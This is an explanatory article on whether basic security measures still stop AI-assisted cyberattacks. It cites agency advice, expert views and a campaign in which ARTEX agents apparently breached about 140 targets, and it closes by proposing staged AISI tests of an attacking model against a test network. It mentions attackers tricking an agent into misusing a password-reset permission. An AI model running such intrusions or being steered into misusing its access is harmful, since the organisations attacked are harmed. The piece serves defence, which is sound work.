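The agencies say that basic security measures still work because AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster. CISA wrote in its alert of 30 November that tools such as ARTEX change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. The UK's NCSC likewise found that the tools mostly exploited default or leaked passwords, wrong settings and weak connections between programs. A company that fixes these problems stops such attacks whether a person or a model runs them.

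In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray also argues that organisations should secure the basics before buying AI tools. They need to know what they own and which systems are exposed before any tool can protect them. The low compliance figures strengthen his argument, since new advice would not help organisations that have not followed existing advice.

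Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks the usual basic security measures leave too much exposed. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, so a small company with an unusual website could expect only crude automated scans. Cheap AI agents can now study such a company's forgotten web pages and old code as closely as a person would. In one campaign, a Chinese group used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to CrowdStrike figures in The Vanguard USA.

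Roth also doubts that faster detection will solve the problem, because an alert may arrive in seconds while managers take an hour to decide whether to shut down a system. Roth proposes that companies keep only the connections, features and long-lasting passwords they can justify, and withdraw some services completely. This is a stricter version of the agencies' advice to reduce exposure, and its drawback is that customers lose the withdrawn services.

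Model progress weakens some of the basic measures more than others. If the utility disconnects an old server, a better model still can't reach it over the internet. If it removes an agent's permission to reset administrators' passwords, a cleverer attacker can't trick the agent into using that permission. But patching and human monitoring work only if the defender is faster than the attacker, so these are the parts of the advice that need revising as models improve. The agencies have revised their advice on how quickly to patch more than anything else.

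Zero Energy is the strongest public evidence that good basic security may fail, but its hardened network did not follow all of the agencies' advice. It had a misconfigured router, missing patches and no security team, so the result does not show whether a network that followed all of the advice would have survived.

The agencies have acknowledged that basic security will not be enough in the long run. ASD said so in its second update, and Computer Weekly reported that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, called in May for cyber security to be reimagined, with AI agents built into national defence. The NCSC expects such defences to take time to mature and wants organisations to put basic security first until then. Murray wants companies to build software that is secure by construction, so that models have fewer flaws to find, though this would not help a utility whose program is already twelve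 years old.

AISI could test which basic measures still stop the best models by adding them to Zero Energy one at a time. It could correct the router, install the missing patches, turn on Credential Guard and then bring in a security team, with 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at each stage. At the median cost of a successful run, those 48 runs would cost about $8,000 in tokens. Failed runs might cost more, and the security team would certainly add to the total. Agencies could then tell organisations which measure to pay for first.
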